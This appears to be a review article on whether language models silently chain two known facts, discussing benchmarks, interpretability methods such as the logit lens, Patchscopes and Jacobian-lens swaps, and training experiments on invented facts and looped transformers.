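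Other recent tests are easier to pass by using shortcuts. In *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* (2026), three models with between one and two billion parameters knew nearly all the individual facts in 20 two-hop chains and answered between 11 and 14 of the combined questions correctly. One chain runs from the Eiffel Tower to France to Paris, and a model could get that right just by knowing where the tower is. The mistakes are more revealing, because the models typically gave the intermediate answer, such as "Denmark" when asked for the capital of Hamlet's country. They seem to have taken the first step in the chain, although they may have answered "Denmark" only because it is strongly associated with "Hamlet".

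Detkov, Karish and colleagues (2026), in *ImplicitHop*, tested recent open models from the DeepSeek, Kimi and Nemotron families on chains of facts from Wikidata, with reasoning switched off. When the models had learned every fact in a chain, they answered 37% to 64% of two-hop questions correctly from memory, and at most 12% of questions with four or more hops. The researchers discarded chains in which Wikidata directly linked two entities that weren't neighbours in the chain, or in which one entity's name contained a later one. These filters are weaker than those of SOCRATES. One example question is when the director of *Jaws* was born, and any short biography of Steven Spielberg contains both the film and the year. Many of the correct answers may therefore come from association.

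The same study also tested models on questions they couldn't answer by association. The researchers gave every entity an invented name, put the facts in the prompt, and mixed in 16 decoy chains with the same relations, so a model had to follow the right chain from its start. All three models answered every two-hop question correctly, and at least 94% of the three-hop questions. They can evidently chain facts silently without a shortcut, at least when the facts are in the prompt. Even then, the ability is inconsistent, since the same models correctly named a point exactly two steps away in a random network only 9% to 40% of the time.

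Real names made the longest chains easier. With the facts in the prompt, the models answered 4% to 29% of six-hop questions correctly with invented names and 36% to 71% with real ones. From memory alone, they answered 2% to 6% correctly. Detkov and colleagues explain the improvement by saying that familiar names let a model use both the prompt and its stored facts. But familiar names also trigger any associations the model learned between the start and end of the chain, and the experiment doesn't separate the two effects.

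## What happens inside the model between question and answer?

A correct answer alone doesn't show how a model reached it, so researchers have searched models' internal states for the bridge entity. More recent experiments replace it with a different entity and check whether the answer changes to match.

### Tracing the singer in LLaMA-2

In February 2024, Yang and colleagues ran such a search with TwoHopFact, a dataset of 45,595 two-hop prompts about well-known entities from Wikidata. The prompts cover 52 types of question, such as the mother of a song's singer, and each has a matching one-hop prompt. They tested three sizes of Meta's LLaMA-2.

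For the first hop, the researchers applied the logit lens at the end of the phrase "the singer of 'Superstition'" and calculated an entity recall score:

recall score at layer l = log softmax(LayerNorm(xˡ) W)["Stevie"]

Here xˡ is the residual stream after layer l, and LayerNorm rescales it the same way the model does before its output step. The matrix W gives every token in the vocabulary a score, and softmax turns the scores into probabilities. The recall score is the log probability that the lens assigns to the first token of the singer's name.

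A single recall score is hard to interpret, so the researchers compared prompts. They replaced "Superstition" with "Thriller", or "the singer of" with "a plagiarist of". If the score for "Stevie" was higher with the original wording, they counted that as evidence of the first hop.

For the second hop, they nudged the internal state in the direction that raises the recall score fastest:

new xˡ = xˡ + α × (gradient of the recall score)

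They then checked whether the consistency score starts to rise as α increases from zero. The score measures how closely the predictions after the two-hop and one-hop prompts agree, so a rise means that a stronger representation of Stevie Wonder brings the two-hop prediction closer to what the model predicts when asked directly about his mother. The table gives the share of prompts that passed each test, at the layer with the highest share.

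| Test | 7B | 13B | 70B | Chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First hop, changing the song | 71% | 72% | 78% | 50% |
| First hop, changing the relation | 63% | 64% | 76% | 50% |
| Second hop | 64% | 65% | 61% | 50% |

As models get larger, the evidence gets stronger for the first hop but not for the second. Yang and colleagues suggest this could explain why the compositionality gap did not shrink in larger GPT-3 models.

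The 71% includes every prompt in which the score rose, however slightly, and half of all prompts would show a rise by chance. It is therefore not the share of prompts in which the 7B model identified the singer. A model that recalled the bridge entity in 42% of prompts, and whose score moved at random in the rest, would also reach 71% (42 + 58/2).

Both tests succeeded together in about 40% of cases, against a chance rate of 25%. For the 7B model, the highest figures were 46% when the song changed and 38% when the relation changed. These figures are little evidence that the two hops work together, because they are close to what we would expect if the two results were unrelated. Multiplying the tests' separate peak success rates gives 45% (0.71 × 0.64) and 40% (0.63 × 0.64). This calculation is rough because the peaks come from different layers, but most of the excess over 25% arises because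 each test succeeds more than half the time.

Some types of question did much better than average. When the question asked for the national anthem of the country led by a named president, both tests succeeded on 66% to 82% of prompts, depending on the model and the substitution. In the best case, 12 of the 52 types passed the researchers' threshold for strong evidence. The paper's abstract describes the pathway as used in more than 80% of prompts of these types, but the threshold for both hops together was 64% (80% of 80%).

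The consistency score in the second test compares two separate runs from outside the model, so it cannot detect whether the model itself checks for consistency. The tests may also miss some reasoning because they measure one position, one layer at a time, and only the first token of a name. Yang and colleagues therefore think their figures could be a lower bound.

### Where each hop happens

Biran, Gottesman and colleagues (2024), in *Hopping Too Late*, studied which layers the two hops take place in. One of their prompts is "The spouse of the performer of Imagine is", where the bridge entity is John Lennon and the answer is Yoko Ono. They dropped questions that a model could still answer when the prompt left out either the song or the word "performer", which removed many shortcuts.

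The researchers read the internal states with a method called Patchscopes. It takes a state from the model's run on the question and puts it into a second prompt, where it replaces the state at the final letter, x. Before the x, this prompt gives short descriptions of Syria, Leonardo DiCaprio and Samsung. The model then continues the text. If it writes that John Lennon was an English musician, the state presumably encoded Lennon. Unlike the logit lens, this method can find an entity in early layers, before its name ranks among the likely next words.

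The table shows the average layer at which each entity first became readable, for questions the models answered correctly. "Last word" means the final "is" of the prompt, from which the model predicts its answer.

| Model | Total layers | Bridge at the head entity | Bridge at the last word | Answer at the last word |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 2 7B | 32 | 8.9 | 15.3 | 16.2 |
| LLaMA 2 13B | 40 | 7.7 | 18.2 | 16.9 |
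| LLaMA 3 8B | 32 | 8.9 | 14.3 | 13.5 |
| LLaMA 3 70B | 80 | 27.1 | 35.2 | 30.7 |
| Pythia 6.9B | 32 | 5.4 | 11.4 | 14.1 |
| Pythia 12B | 36 | 5.0 | 12.2 | 13.5 |

In every model, Lennon becomes readable at "Imagine" before Yoko Ono becomes readable at the last word. Biran and colleagues infer that early layers resolve the first hop, middle layers carry the result to the last word, and later layers resolve the second hop. In 78% to 97% of correct cases, at least one of three tests found a sign of information passing between the two positions. One test blocked attention from the last word to the head entity across seven layers at a time, and the other two decoded the states.

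At the last word, the answer becomes readable before the bridge does, on average, in three of the six models. This doesn't contradict the sequence, because the model could use the bridge at the position of "Imagine" and send forward only what it needs. Patchscopes also misses a lot, finding the bridge at the head entity in only 46% to 75% of the correct cases, and each average leaves out the questions where it found nothing.

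The title refers to the researchers' explanation for failures, which is that the bridge appears too late for the remaining layers to supply the second fact. The timing only modestly supports this. When a model had learned both facts but answered the two-hop question wrongly, the bridge appeared 0.2 to 3 layers later than in correct cases in four models, and slightly earlier in the other two.

Back-patching tests the explanation more directly. The researchers run a prompt and save the state at a late layer, such as layer 20. They then run the same prompt again and insert the saved state at an earlier layer, such as layer 5. The layers after layer 5 can then work on a state that already contains the results of the first 20. This gives the model a second pass through some of its layers without any new training or information.

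Back-patching repaired between 32% and 66% of the failures, depending on the model and the position. These are best-case figures, because the researchers counted a question as repaired if any combination of source and target layer produced the correct answer, and a 32-layer model has 496 such combinations. If the correct answer was already a close second, some patches might have moved it into first place merely by disturbing the model's internal state. To know how many repairs happened this way, we would need to compare them with the results of an equal number of unrelated disturbances.

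Even so, the repairs suggest that in many failures, the model has the facts and can combine them if given a second pass. Whether the later layers lack a usable copy of the second fact depends on how training stores facts.

### Dallas, Texas and Austin

A bridge can be readable inside the model without affecting the answer, so replacing it and checking whether the answer changes gives stronger evidence that the model uses it. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey et al., 2025) gives a clear example from Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku. When asked for the capital of the state containing Dallas, the model answers "Austin" without writing "Texas".

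The researchers built a substitute for the model's MLPs from units called features, each of which tends to respond to one recognisable concept. They traced how the features influenced one another on this prompt. Features for Dallas activated features for Texas. The Texas features and features for "capital" together activated features that make the model output "Austin".

The trace also contained a direct connection that bypassed Texas and ran from Dallas to the features for "Austin". Many texts mention the two cities together, so this looks like an ordinary learned association. The model used both routes in the same run, and they led to the same answer.

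To test the route through Texas, the researchers suppressed the Texas features in the original model and put in the California features from a similar prompt about Oakland. The model then answered "Sacramento". The prompt still contained "Dallas", so the answer should have stayed "Austin" if the direct association had determined it.

The experiment shows that the intermediate state can determine the answer, but it doesn't measure how much each route contributes in a normal run. The intervention can activate a feature more strongly than the model would on its own, which can outweigh the direct route. The model used both reasoning and recall for this prompt.

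A diagram of features describes a substitute model that reproduces the original imperfectly, and one well-chosen prompt can't show how common the pattern is.

### The Jacobian lens

In July 2026, Anthropic researchers reported experiments on many more prompts and newer models in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*. They introduced the Jacobian lens, a reading method that corrects a weakness of the logit lens. The logit lens treats a state from the middle of the model as if it were already in the form the output step expects, which works fairly well in late layers and badly in early ones.

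The Jacobian lens estimates how later layers would transform the state. If someone slightly changes the state h at layer l and position t, the final-layer states at that position and all later ones will change a little too. A matrix of derivatives, called a Jacobian, describes this response. The researchers averaged it over positions and over 1,000 samples of text similar to training data:

Jₗ = average of ∂h(final layer, t′) / ∂h(layer l, t), for t′ ≥ t

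lens(h) = softmax(W · norm(Jₗ h))

W is again the model's output matrix. If Jₗ left the state unchanged, the result would be the logit lens. In a single prompt, a state's effect depends on both what the state represents and what that prompt requires, so averaging across many contexts helps pick out the words that the state tends to make the model say, now or later.

On the prompt "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", the lens showed "spider" in the middle layers of Claude Sonnet 4.5, although the word was in neither the prompt nor the answer. When Claude Opus 4.5 correctly completed "( 4 + 17 ) * 2 + 7 =" with 49, the lens showed the intermediate results 21 and then 42, followed by 49. The 21 reached the top of the list about 71% of the way through the layers, and the 42 about eight percentage points later. In another test, Sonnet 4.5 had to work out 3² − 2 silently while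 copying an unrelated sentence about a painting. Partway through the word "crookedly", the lens showed "nine" and, in later layers, "seven".

The lens associates each word in the vocabulary with a direction in the residual stream. To swap the bridge from "spider" to "ant", the researchers measured how strongly the state pointed in each of those two directions and exchanged the values, leaving the rest of the state unchanged. They did this at every position in the prompt, and the model's answer changed from 8 to 6.

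They repeated the test on 50 two-hop prompts, choosing each replacement at random from the same category as the bridge. The answer changed to match the new bridge in 54% of cases for Claude Haiku 4.5 and 70% for both Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5. A shortcut from the words of the question to the answer would not produce this result, because the words stayed the same.

The "spider" direction might already contain a bit of "8", in which case swapping it would change the answer directly. To test this, the researchers also swapped the answers themselves, layer by layer. If the bridge swap were changing the answer directly, both swaps should have taken effect at the same depth, but the bridge swap took effect earlier, by a median of about 17% of the model's depth.

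A single swap can also redirect several lookups. When the researchers replaced "France" with "China" in the internal states, Sonnet 4.5 gave China's capital, language or continent, depending on which one the prompt asked for. So different lookups can use the same representation of a country, as reusable composition requires. But across 16 kinds of lookup, only 76 of 192 swaps worked, and 101 worked when the intervention was twice as strong. Swaps worked best for countries and worst for number words.

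**Readable but unused information.** The researchers built a representation of each bridge entity without using the lens. They averaged the model's states across several prompts that implied it, then subtracted the average for all entities. They split the result into a part made up of a few lens directions and a remainder. The first part held only about 10% to 15% of the variance.

| What they swapped | Answer changed to match (90 prompts) |
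|---|---|
| Lens directions for the two words | 60% |
| The part made up of lens directions | 61% |
| The remainder | 28% |
| The remainder, with the lens directions held at their original values | 6% |

Most of the information about the bridge therefore had little effect on the answer unless it passed through a small part of the state. A classifier could identify "spider" from the rest of the state alone, which is an example of the weakness of probes.

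**Suppressing the intermediate words.** In a broader test, the researchers removed the ten most active lens directions at each position across a band of layers, sparing words the model was already likely to output. Two-hop accuracy fell from nearly perfect to almost zero with the widest band. Scores for multiple-choice questions, sentiment classification and judging grammar barely changed. Accuracy on maths word problems fell much less when the model wrote out its steps, perhaps because it no longer had to hold each step internally after writing it down.

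Suppression also sharply reduced performance on translation, summaries and TriviaQA, a set of general-knowledge questions, so the damage was not specific to chaining facts. It may disrupt the free recall of specific content, which two-hop questions need at both steps. The swaps are better evidence of composition because they are expected to produce a particular new answer rather than a general decline.

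### What the swaps suggest about checking

In each successful swap, the new bridge conflicted with words still in the prompt, since ants don't spin webs and Dallas is not in California. The model still gave the answer for the wrong animal or state. A working check that compared the bridge with the question should have prevented this, but most of the swaps tested on Sonnet and Opus succeeded.

This counts against a strong form of silent checking, but it isn't conclusive. The researchers forced the change at every position, so a check that would otherwise have restored "spider" might have failed because the intervention kept removing it. The remaining 30% of cases could include some in which the model resisted the change, but the swap could also have been too weak, or the model could have represented the bridge in a form that the lens doesn't capture.

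Another experiment in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* suggests that the lens could miss a check. Sonnet 4.5 read a Spanish passage, and the researchers swapped "Spanish" for "French" in its internal states. When they asked for a famous author in the passage's language, the model named Victor Hugo instead of Gabriel García Márquez. But when they inserted a French sentence into the passage and asked whether the language changed partway through, the model still said yes despite the swap. It could detect the mismatch using information that the swap didn't change. A silent check on facts might likewise use information that the lens doesn't show.

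The lens also cannot find concepts that need more than one token, such as many names of people, books and places.

### Answers that appear before the bridge

Most of these experiments use two-hop questions. *Layer-Order Inversion*, from January 2026, applied Patchscopes to questions with up to four hops from MQuAKE, the dataset that Ju and colleagues used to study shortcuts. It looked at questions for which a model got the multi-hop answer and every single fact right. If the model worked through the hops in order, the first bridge should become readable at the head entity before the final answer becomes readable at the last word. The results for Llama 3 8B, which has 32 layers, were:

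| Hops | First bridge readable (average layer) | Final answer readable (average layer) | Questions where the answer came first |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4.6 | 10.1 | 37% |
| 3 | 4.1 | 4.6 | 46% |
| 4 | 5.6 | 4.2 | 70% |

On four-hop questions, the order was reversed on average. On two-hop questions, the answer came first in more than a third of the individual questions where both entities were readable, so the researchers' statement that there is no inversion in two-hop questions is true only of the averages.

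Some researchers propose that a model can recall possible answers before it has found each intermediate answer. As the model reads the question, the words so far may make some answers more likely at the last position. Deeper attention layers then select the answer from what the model has recalled. On this view, hop-by-hop reasoning is the most likely of several routes, and the early appearance of the answer resembles an intuition that can influence the final choice.

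The early answers may matter less than they seem to. Patchscopes produces noisy text from early layers, and the researchers note that common countries and cities can turn up by coincidence. This may happen more often for questions with more hops if their answers are more often well-known places. When the researchers discarded the 90% of Patchscopes outputs that were least similar to the question, the gap for four-hop questions shrank from 1.4 layers to 0.2. A second filter left a gap of 0.8 layers. In the other model, GPT-J, the first bridge appeared before the answer on average at every question length.

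In causal tests, the researchers replaced individual states with states from a run in which they had corrupted the name of the head entity. In Llama 3, replacing early-layer states at the last few words of the prompt affected the answer much less than replacing them at the head entity. In GPT-J, the last few words mattered more. Llama 3 showed the clearest inversion but depended less on early-layer states at the end of the prompt, so an answer can be readable at layer 4 without causing the model's output.

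Shortcuts could explain part of the result, since the two ends of many MQuAKE chains appear together in ordinary text. Models of this size rarely answer four-hop questions by composition, so the questions they get right are probably those most likely to have a shortcut. We would expect an early answer in those cases. The 70% may therefore reflect which four-hop questions Llama 3 can answer more than how it handles long chains in general.

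### Several candidate bridges at once

Shalev, Feder and Goldstein (2024), in *Distributional reasoning in LLMs*, found that models often represent several candidates for the bridge entity at once. When Llama-2-13B was asked for the first letter of the colour of a common banana, "yellow", "brown" and "green" were active in its middle layers. The letters y, b and g then became active in later layers.

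The researchers studied 6,547 questions about celebrities' birthplaces from Compositional Celebrities, the dataset that Press and colleagues introduced. The bridge is always a country, and the final answer is something like its capital or calling code. For each question, they used the logit lens to measure how active each of 117 countries was in a middle layer. They then tried to predict how active each possible answer would be in the last layer, using a linear model:

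A₂ = Q × A₁

A₁ lists the activations of the countries, and A₂ lists those of the answers. The matrix Q depends on the second hop, such as "capital of", but not on the person. If Japan's activation is strong in the middle layers and South Korea's is weak, then Tokyo's should be strong in the last layer and Seoul's weak, whoever the question is about.

On average across question types, the countries' activations explained more than half of the variation in the answers' activations from about two thirds of the way through the models. For calling codes in Llama-2-13B, they explained 86%. On average, the countries' activations in the middle layers predicted the final result better than the answers' activations in those layers did.

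The pattern also appeared when there was no right answer. The researchers fitted the linear models on real celebrities and applied them to 100 invented names. The predictions were less accurate but still explained over 30% of the variation on average, and 61% for calling codes. The language model still activates some countries for an invented person, along with the matching answers, so the second lookup can use a guessed country.

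Shalev and colleagues acknowledge that these are correlations. A Japanese-sounding surname, even an invented one, could make both "Japan" and "Tokyo" more likely without "Japan" leading to "Tokyo". The researchers argue that this is harder to believe when a whole list of candidate countries and their capitals appears in matching order. But a name that suggests East Asia could activate several countries and their capitals in roughly the same order. Swapping one candidate country and checking whether its capital changes too would separate the two explanations. The Jacobian lens swaps did something similar for the leading candidate in newer models, but not for weaker candidates.

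### Do these accounts conflict?

A model could take the hops in order and still carry several candidates through each one. For example, it could activate Japan, South Korea and China in its middle layers and only later activate their capitals. Even if the leading country is only slightly more active than the next, the model may give a single capital without any sign of doubt.

Layer-order inversion conflicts with the strict claim that a model always resolves each bridge before it makes any progress on the answer. The Dallas example already rules out that claim, because the direct association with Austin doesn't depend on identifying Texas first. The inversion is still compatible with the weaker claim that a bridge often helps to determine the answer. The wording alone could first push the model towards an answer, which the result of the lookups could later strengthen or replace.

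Much of the apparent disagreement also comes from treating the first layer where a tool can read an entity as the layer where the model computes it. The logit lens works only when the entity's name is close to output form, and Patchscopes works only when the model can decode the state in an unrelated prompt. The model may use an entity well before either tool can read it. Readings from different positions are even harder to order, because a tool may work better at one position than at another.

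The swaps avoid this problem, and they support composition through a bridge more strongly than any of the readings. Their main limitation is that the success rates of 54% to 70% come from two-hop prompts on Anthropic's models, whereas the clearest inversions are in four-hop questions on Llama 3 8B. A useful next experiment would swap the first bridge in the four-hop questions where the final answer became readable first. If the answer changed to match the new bridge, the early answer was at most a hint that later computation could override. If it stayed the same, the model had probably gone straight from the words of the question to the answer.

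## Why do models fail to combine two facts they know?

Balesni and colleagues trained language models on facts about invented couples. In one example, Russ is married to Hay, and Hay was born in a city called Showing. The models could repeat each fact when asked. But when the researchers asked where Russ's spouse was born and told the models to answer directly, accuracy was no better than chance.

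The dataset had 693 such chains. The models trained on the separate facts in every chain, and also on the two-hop questions for 450 of them, to practice combining facts. The test used the two-hop questions for the other 243. Every question appeared in 30 wordings. Llama 3 8B, Qwen 2.5 7B, GPT-4o mini and GPT-4o all failed the test when they answered without writing out the steps, although they could answer many of the same questions when they wrote them out.

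Llama and Qwen gave the correct answers about the same probability as answers shuffled at random between questions. The models therefore did not favour the right city, even as a close second to a wrong one.

The researchers then tried two fixes on Llama. The first was to control where the model stores each fact, since the second fact has to be in a later layer than the first. If training stored facts in random layers, about half the pairs would be in the right order, so accuracy should be near 50% if order were the only problem. To enforce the right order, the researchers trained only layers 0 to 12 on the first facts and only layers 12 to 24 on the second facts, but the model still failed to combine them.

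The second repair rewarded the model during training for representing Hay internally when it read a question about Russ's spouse. The model learned to do this for the chains it was trained on but not for new ones, so the experiment can't show whether a model that represents Hay would then find Showing.

### Shared documents and natural facts

Llama did combine invented facts when both facts of a chain always appeared in the same training document. Balesni and colleagues acknowledge that Llama may have only associated the subject of the question (Russ) with the answer (Showing), since such a document puts the two names near each other.

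The effect of putting other text between the facts depended on the text. Remarks about the couple's height and hobbies did little harm. Facts about three other couples lowered accuracy but left it above chance. Facts about ten other couples reduced it to chance, though the correct city was still slightly more probable than a random one. A model could produce this pattern by linking Russ with every city in his document, which would beat a chance level based on all the cities in the dataset. A better test would compare how often the model names the correct city with how often it names another city from the same document.

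Better evidence of composition comes from pairing an invented fact with a natural one. For example, the researchers taught Llama that Nadia Hassan-Virtanen's favourite programming language is Scala, then asked who created her favourite language. Llama could know from its original training that Martin Odersky created Scala. Across 17 small sets of invented facts, Llama correctly answered over 99% of questions about the invented facts, about 65% of questions about the natural facts, and about 20% of the two-hop questions. If it got two-hop questions right only when it knew the natural fact, it combined the facts in roughly 30% of the cases where it knew both (20/65).

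Llama can't have memorised a link between Nadia and Odersky, though some of the other sets may be easier to guess. In one, for example, her country of birth is Finland, and Virtanen is a common Finnish surname.

Balesni and colleagues find the contrast with two invented facts surprising and do not explain it. In all 17 sets, the invented fact came first and the natural fact second. This order may be a clue, because experiments on much smaller models suggest that composition usually fails at the second fact.

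### Which fact needs practice?

Many of these experiments follow the design of *Grokked Transformers are Implicit Reasoners* (2024), in which Boshi Wang and colleagues trained small transformers from scratch on a made-up network of facts. They used arbitrary symbols for every entity and relation, which let them control everything the models saw. The models learned to answer new two-hop questions only after training far beyond the point where they had memorised the training examples, a delayed generalisation known as "grokking" (Venuto and Venuto, *Implicit Reasoning in Transformers*, 2026). They still could not answer two-hop questions using facts they had seen only on their own.

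*Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough* tests the first and second facts separately, using a network of 2,000 entities and 40,000 facts. The model saw 5% of the facts, the "unpractised" ones, only on their own. It saw the other 95%, the "practised" ones, both on their own and in 273,600 two-hop training questions, where each fact appeared on average about seven times as the first hop and seven times as the second.

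To see how this works, we can replace the symbols with names and suppose that a model has learned four facts:

- Mira's teacher is Omar (practised).
- Omar's birthplace is Leeds (practised).
- Tom's teacher is Omar (unpractised).
- Omar's employer is Acme (unpractised).

These facts give four two-hop questions, none of which appeared in training. The table shows how well the model did on each type.

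| Question | First fact | Second fact | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mira's teacher's birthplace | Practised | Practised | 100% |
| Tom's teacher's birthplace | Unpractised | Practised | Over 80% |
| Mira's teacher's employer | Practised | Unpractised | Almost 0% |
| Tom's teacher's employer | Unpractised | Unpractised | Almost 0% |

The model could recall each fact individually, so missing knowledge doesn't explain the zero scores. Accuracy fell somewhat when the first fact was unpractised, but the model got almost no answers right when the second fact was unpractised.

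The model quickly learned the answers to its training questions. At that stage, the logit lens showed the final answer before the bridge had clearly formed, which suggests that the model had memorised the answers. It later learned to answer new questions like the one about the birthplace of Mira's teacher, and after that, questions like the one about Tom's teacher. The full run took 3.5 million training steps.

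The researchers linked this sequence to changes in how the model represents the bridge entity. In their eight-layer model, a representation of Omar had formed by layer 5 at the position of the word "teacher". They replaced it with the representation of Omar from a different single fact, such as "Sana's neighbour is Omar", and checked whether the model still answered "Leeds". As a control, they replaced it with random noise, and the model failed, so the model was using the state at that position.

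Early in training, the replacement rarely worked, so the model was representing Omar differently depending on how it had reached him. Replacements from practised facts began to work at about the time the model learned to answer questions that combine two practised facts. Replacements from unpractised facts worked later, as accuracy rose on questions like the one about Tom's teacher's birthplace. This timing is only a correlation, but it offers a good explanation of why the first fact needs little practice. Once the model represents Omar in much the same way however it reaches him, whatever it has learned to do with Omar works for Tom's teacher as well as Mira's.

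### What the upper layers learn

On this account, the model fails to use the unpractised second fact because it learns that fact in the wrong layers. When the model sees "Omar's employer" during training, its lower layers can look up Acme, so the upper layers only have to turn the representation of Acme into an output and never need to look up a fact about Omar.

For "Mira's teacher's employer", the lower layers are used to find Omar, so the upper layers have to find Acme from Omar and "employer", which they have never done. They can find Omar's birthplace because the two-hop training questions required it. In effect, the model needs a second copy of each fact in its upper layers, and it gets that copy only by training on questions that use the fact as the second hop.

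The researchers tested this by blocking attention in a few layers at a time. For a single fact such as Omar's employer, they blocked attention from "employer" to "Omar". The model failed when they did this in the lower layers, but blocking layers 6 to 8 had little effect. For two-hop questions, they blocked attention from the second relation to the position where the bridge forms. Doing this in the lower layers barely reduced accuracy, but doing it in layers 6 to 8 reduced accuracy to nearly zero. The upper layers therefore do a lookup for two-hop questions that they don't do for single facts.

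In a further experiment, the researchers fed the upper layers internal representations of pairs such as Omar and "employer", and trained them to output "Acme". The model saw no new two-hop questions, but its accuracy improved substantially on the two kinds it had failed. This is the strongest evidence for the explanation in the standard model, because the training targeted the ability that the upper layers supposedly lack.

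It could also explain why Llama still failed to combine facts when Balesni and colleagues forced it to store the second facts in later layers. Those layers were trained on questions that contained Hay's name, not on a representation of Hay that lower layers had derived from "Russ's spouse". If the two inputs differ in form, the model may be unable to use the second fact even though it is stored in the right layer.

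### Biographies in nine formats

Karmim and colleagues found that models trained on invented biographies depended on practice in a similar way. They split the invented people into two groups of 50,000, with no friendships or enmities between the groups, and in most experiments added two-hop statements about the first group only.

Without any added text, models with 124 million to 774 million parameters all scored 1% on two-hop questions about the second group, even when fine-tuning included two-hop questions about the first group.

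The nine formats differ in whether the added text is written as sentences or structured records, and in whether it names the bridge. For example, "Marcus Halloway's friend Delia Crane was born in Ashford" names the bridge, Delia Crane, while "Marcus Halloway's friend was born in Ashford" omits it. The table shows accuracy on two-hop questions that the models had not practised during fine-tuning.

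| Added text about the first group | First group | Second group |
|---|---|---|
| Single facts as records | 1% | 1% |
| Sentences without the bridge | 54% | 1% |
| Sentences with the bridge | 2% | 2% |
| Records without the bridge | 71% | 1% |
| Records with the bridge | 2% | 2% |
| Both kinds of record | 69% | 1% |
| Both kinds of sentence | 68% | 1% |
| Both kinds of sentence and record | 76% | 1% |
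| All formats, including single-fact records | 71% | 1% |

Forgetting single facts can't be the main cause of the failure. With records that left out the bridge, a Llama-style model answered 99% of single-fact questions about the second group correctly but scored only 1% on two-hop questions. In some conditions, the models did partly forget the second group's single facts, which could have contributed to the failure.

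There are also signs that the first group's success didn't come from composition. Three-hop accuracy stayed at 1% to 2% in every condition, so practice with two hops didn't help with longer chains. In one breakdown of the results for the most successful condition, the model named a person's friend or enemy correctly only 60% of the time, yet it correctly answered 76% of the two-hop questions that depend on that name, so it must have reached at least some correct answers without the bridge. This evidence is less secure than the three-hop failure because the breakdown is hard to reconcile with the main results, which give 99% accuracy on single-fact questions in the same condition.

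Karmim and colleagues conclude that models must see composed facts during pretraining to do implicit multi-hop reasoning. Venuto and Venuto found an exception in a small symbolic model. They showed the model each individual fact a second time, with a meaningless placeholder in front, so that the fact occupied the same positions as the second hop of a two-hop question. The model could then answer new two-hop questions using facts that had never appeared in a composed example, and its accuracy on these questions reached 100%.

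After seeing unpractised facts in the new position, the model could combine them only if practised facts had also appeared with the placeholder. Without any two-hop training questions, it couldn't combine facts at all. Venuto and Venuto suggest that the shared format connects the unpractised facts to a skill the model has learned from the practised facts.

The result doesn't follow directly from the layer explanation, because the lower layers could still look up a fact that comes after a placeholder. But it does suggest that a standard transformer can overcome the problem if its training text is arranged differently. However, the network had only 200 entities, and on a network of 2,000, the model had not reached full accuracy when training ended.

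### Running the same layers twice

Looped transformers, which send the state through the same layers more than once, offer another test of the explanation. If models fail because the upper layers lack facts that the lower layers have, looping should help. The first pass can find Omar, and the second can look up his employer using the layers that learned that fact.

*Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough* tests a design in which the upper four layers share their weights with the lower four. The tests use symbols and natural-language text based on Wikidata5M, a large collection of real-world facts. All the models were trained from scratch.

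| Looped model and data | Both facts practised | Second only | First only | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-style, symbols | 100% | 97% | 97% | 84% |
| Llama-style, symbols | 100% | 99% | 83% | 54% |
| GPT-style, text | 100% | 98% | 79% | 66% |
| Llama-style, text | 99% | 98% | 74% | 62% |

The last two columns cover the questions on which the standard symbolic model scored almost zero. The improvement is large, but its exact size is uncertain because an appendix gives about 60% where the table has 84%. The text results cover only looped models, so they don't show how much the loop helped. *Loop, Think, & Generalize* (2026) also reports that models with shared layers learned to combine unpractised facts, on a network of the same size.

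Looping doesn't always work so well. *DiscoLoop* (Fu, Guo and colleagues, 2026) used a harder test, in which none of the entities in the unpractised facts appeared in any composed example. In the earlier example, Omar's employer was unpractised, but the model had practised looking up his birthplace. In this test, the model would have had no composed examples involving Omar at all. An ordinary looped model correctly answered 71.1% of new two-hop questions about practised entities but only 8.3% of those about unpractised ones.

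The model found the right bridge in both groups. After the first pass, the logit lens gave it a probability of almost 1. But the internal state had a similarity of only about 0.3 to the bridge's embedding, the vector that represents a word when it enters the model (1 means the same direction and 0 means unrelated). The layers had learned to look up facts from embeddings, but in the second pass they received this internal state instead.

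To test this, the researchers took the word that the state most strongly predicted and mixed its embedding into the state before the second pass. With a mixture of about half and half, accuracy approached 100% for both groups without further training. The model had both facts and had already found the bridge, so the failure came from the form in which one step passed its result to the next. Without this change, the model gave wrong answers even though the correct bridge could be read almost perfectly from its internal state.

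Fu and colleagues then built this correction into DiscoLoop, a design that passes on both the internal state and a decoded embedding. It achieved near-perfect accuracy on their symbolic and artificial-language tasks. They also report that DiscoLoop had lower training loss and better benchmark scores than ordinary looped models when trained on real text. These results don't show that better composition caused the gains.

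### From symbols to large language models

The layer explanation fits several results from large pretrained models. Models failed on the invented couples when neither fact had been used in a composed question during training, which is the hardest case in the symbolic experiments. They sometimes answered the questions about Nadia correctly, where the first fact was new and the second was natural. Ordinary text probably uses Scala's creator as the second step of a chain occasionally, in phrases such as "the inventor of the language we use at work". If so, an invented second fact should be much harder to combine than an invented first fact.

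Earlier results on natural facts also fit this explanation. On SOCRATES, models did far better when the bridge was a country than when it was a year. Text often refers to things like the capital of somebody's home country, but rarely to the Olympic host in somebody's birth year, so models may get much more practice with the first kind of lookup. Even Gemini 3 Pro's results on Greenblatt's two-hop questions are compatible with the explanation, because a new combination of facts can still use a well-practised second fact. Back-patching, which repairs some failures, works similarly to looping.

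These explanations were proposed after the fact, and nobody has counted how often pretraining text uses particular facts as second hops. It is also unclear how much practice a large model needs. In symbolic experiments by Wang and colleagues, models learned to answer new two-hop questions only when training included more than about 5.4 composed examples for each individual fact. *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough* reports a ratio of about 0.5 for the question dataset 2WikiMultiHopQA, and had to use a densely connected part of Wikidata5M to reach 7.2.

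The invented couples also had a ratio of 0.5, with one combination for every two single facts in each practised chain. Balesni and colleagues acknowledge that this may have given the models too little reason to learn composition. But more composed examples may not have been enough. They made up 70% of the training text in most of the biography experiments, and the practice still didn't help the models with people outside the practised group.

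In the Andoria experiment by Zhang, Li and Wu, Llama 3 8B answered most two-hop questions correctly after training on text that stated the invented facts indirectly. This result is difficult to explain if models always need practice with composed facts. The training text may have been a form of practice, because the model had to work out which city it was about. If it was not, a large pretrained model can learn to combine new facts under conditions in which the small models fail.

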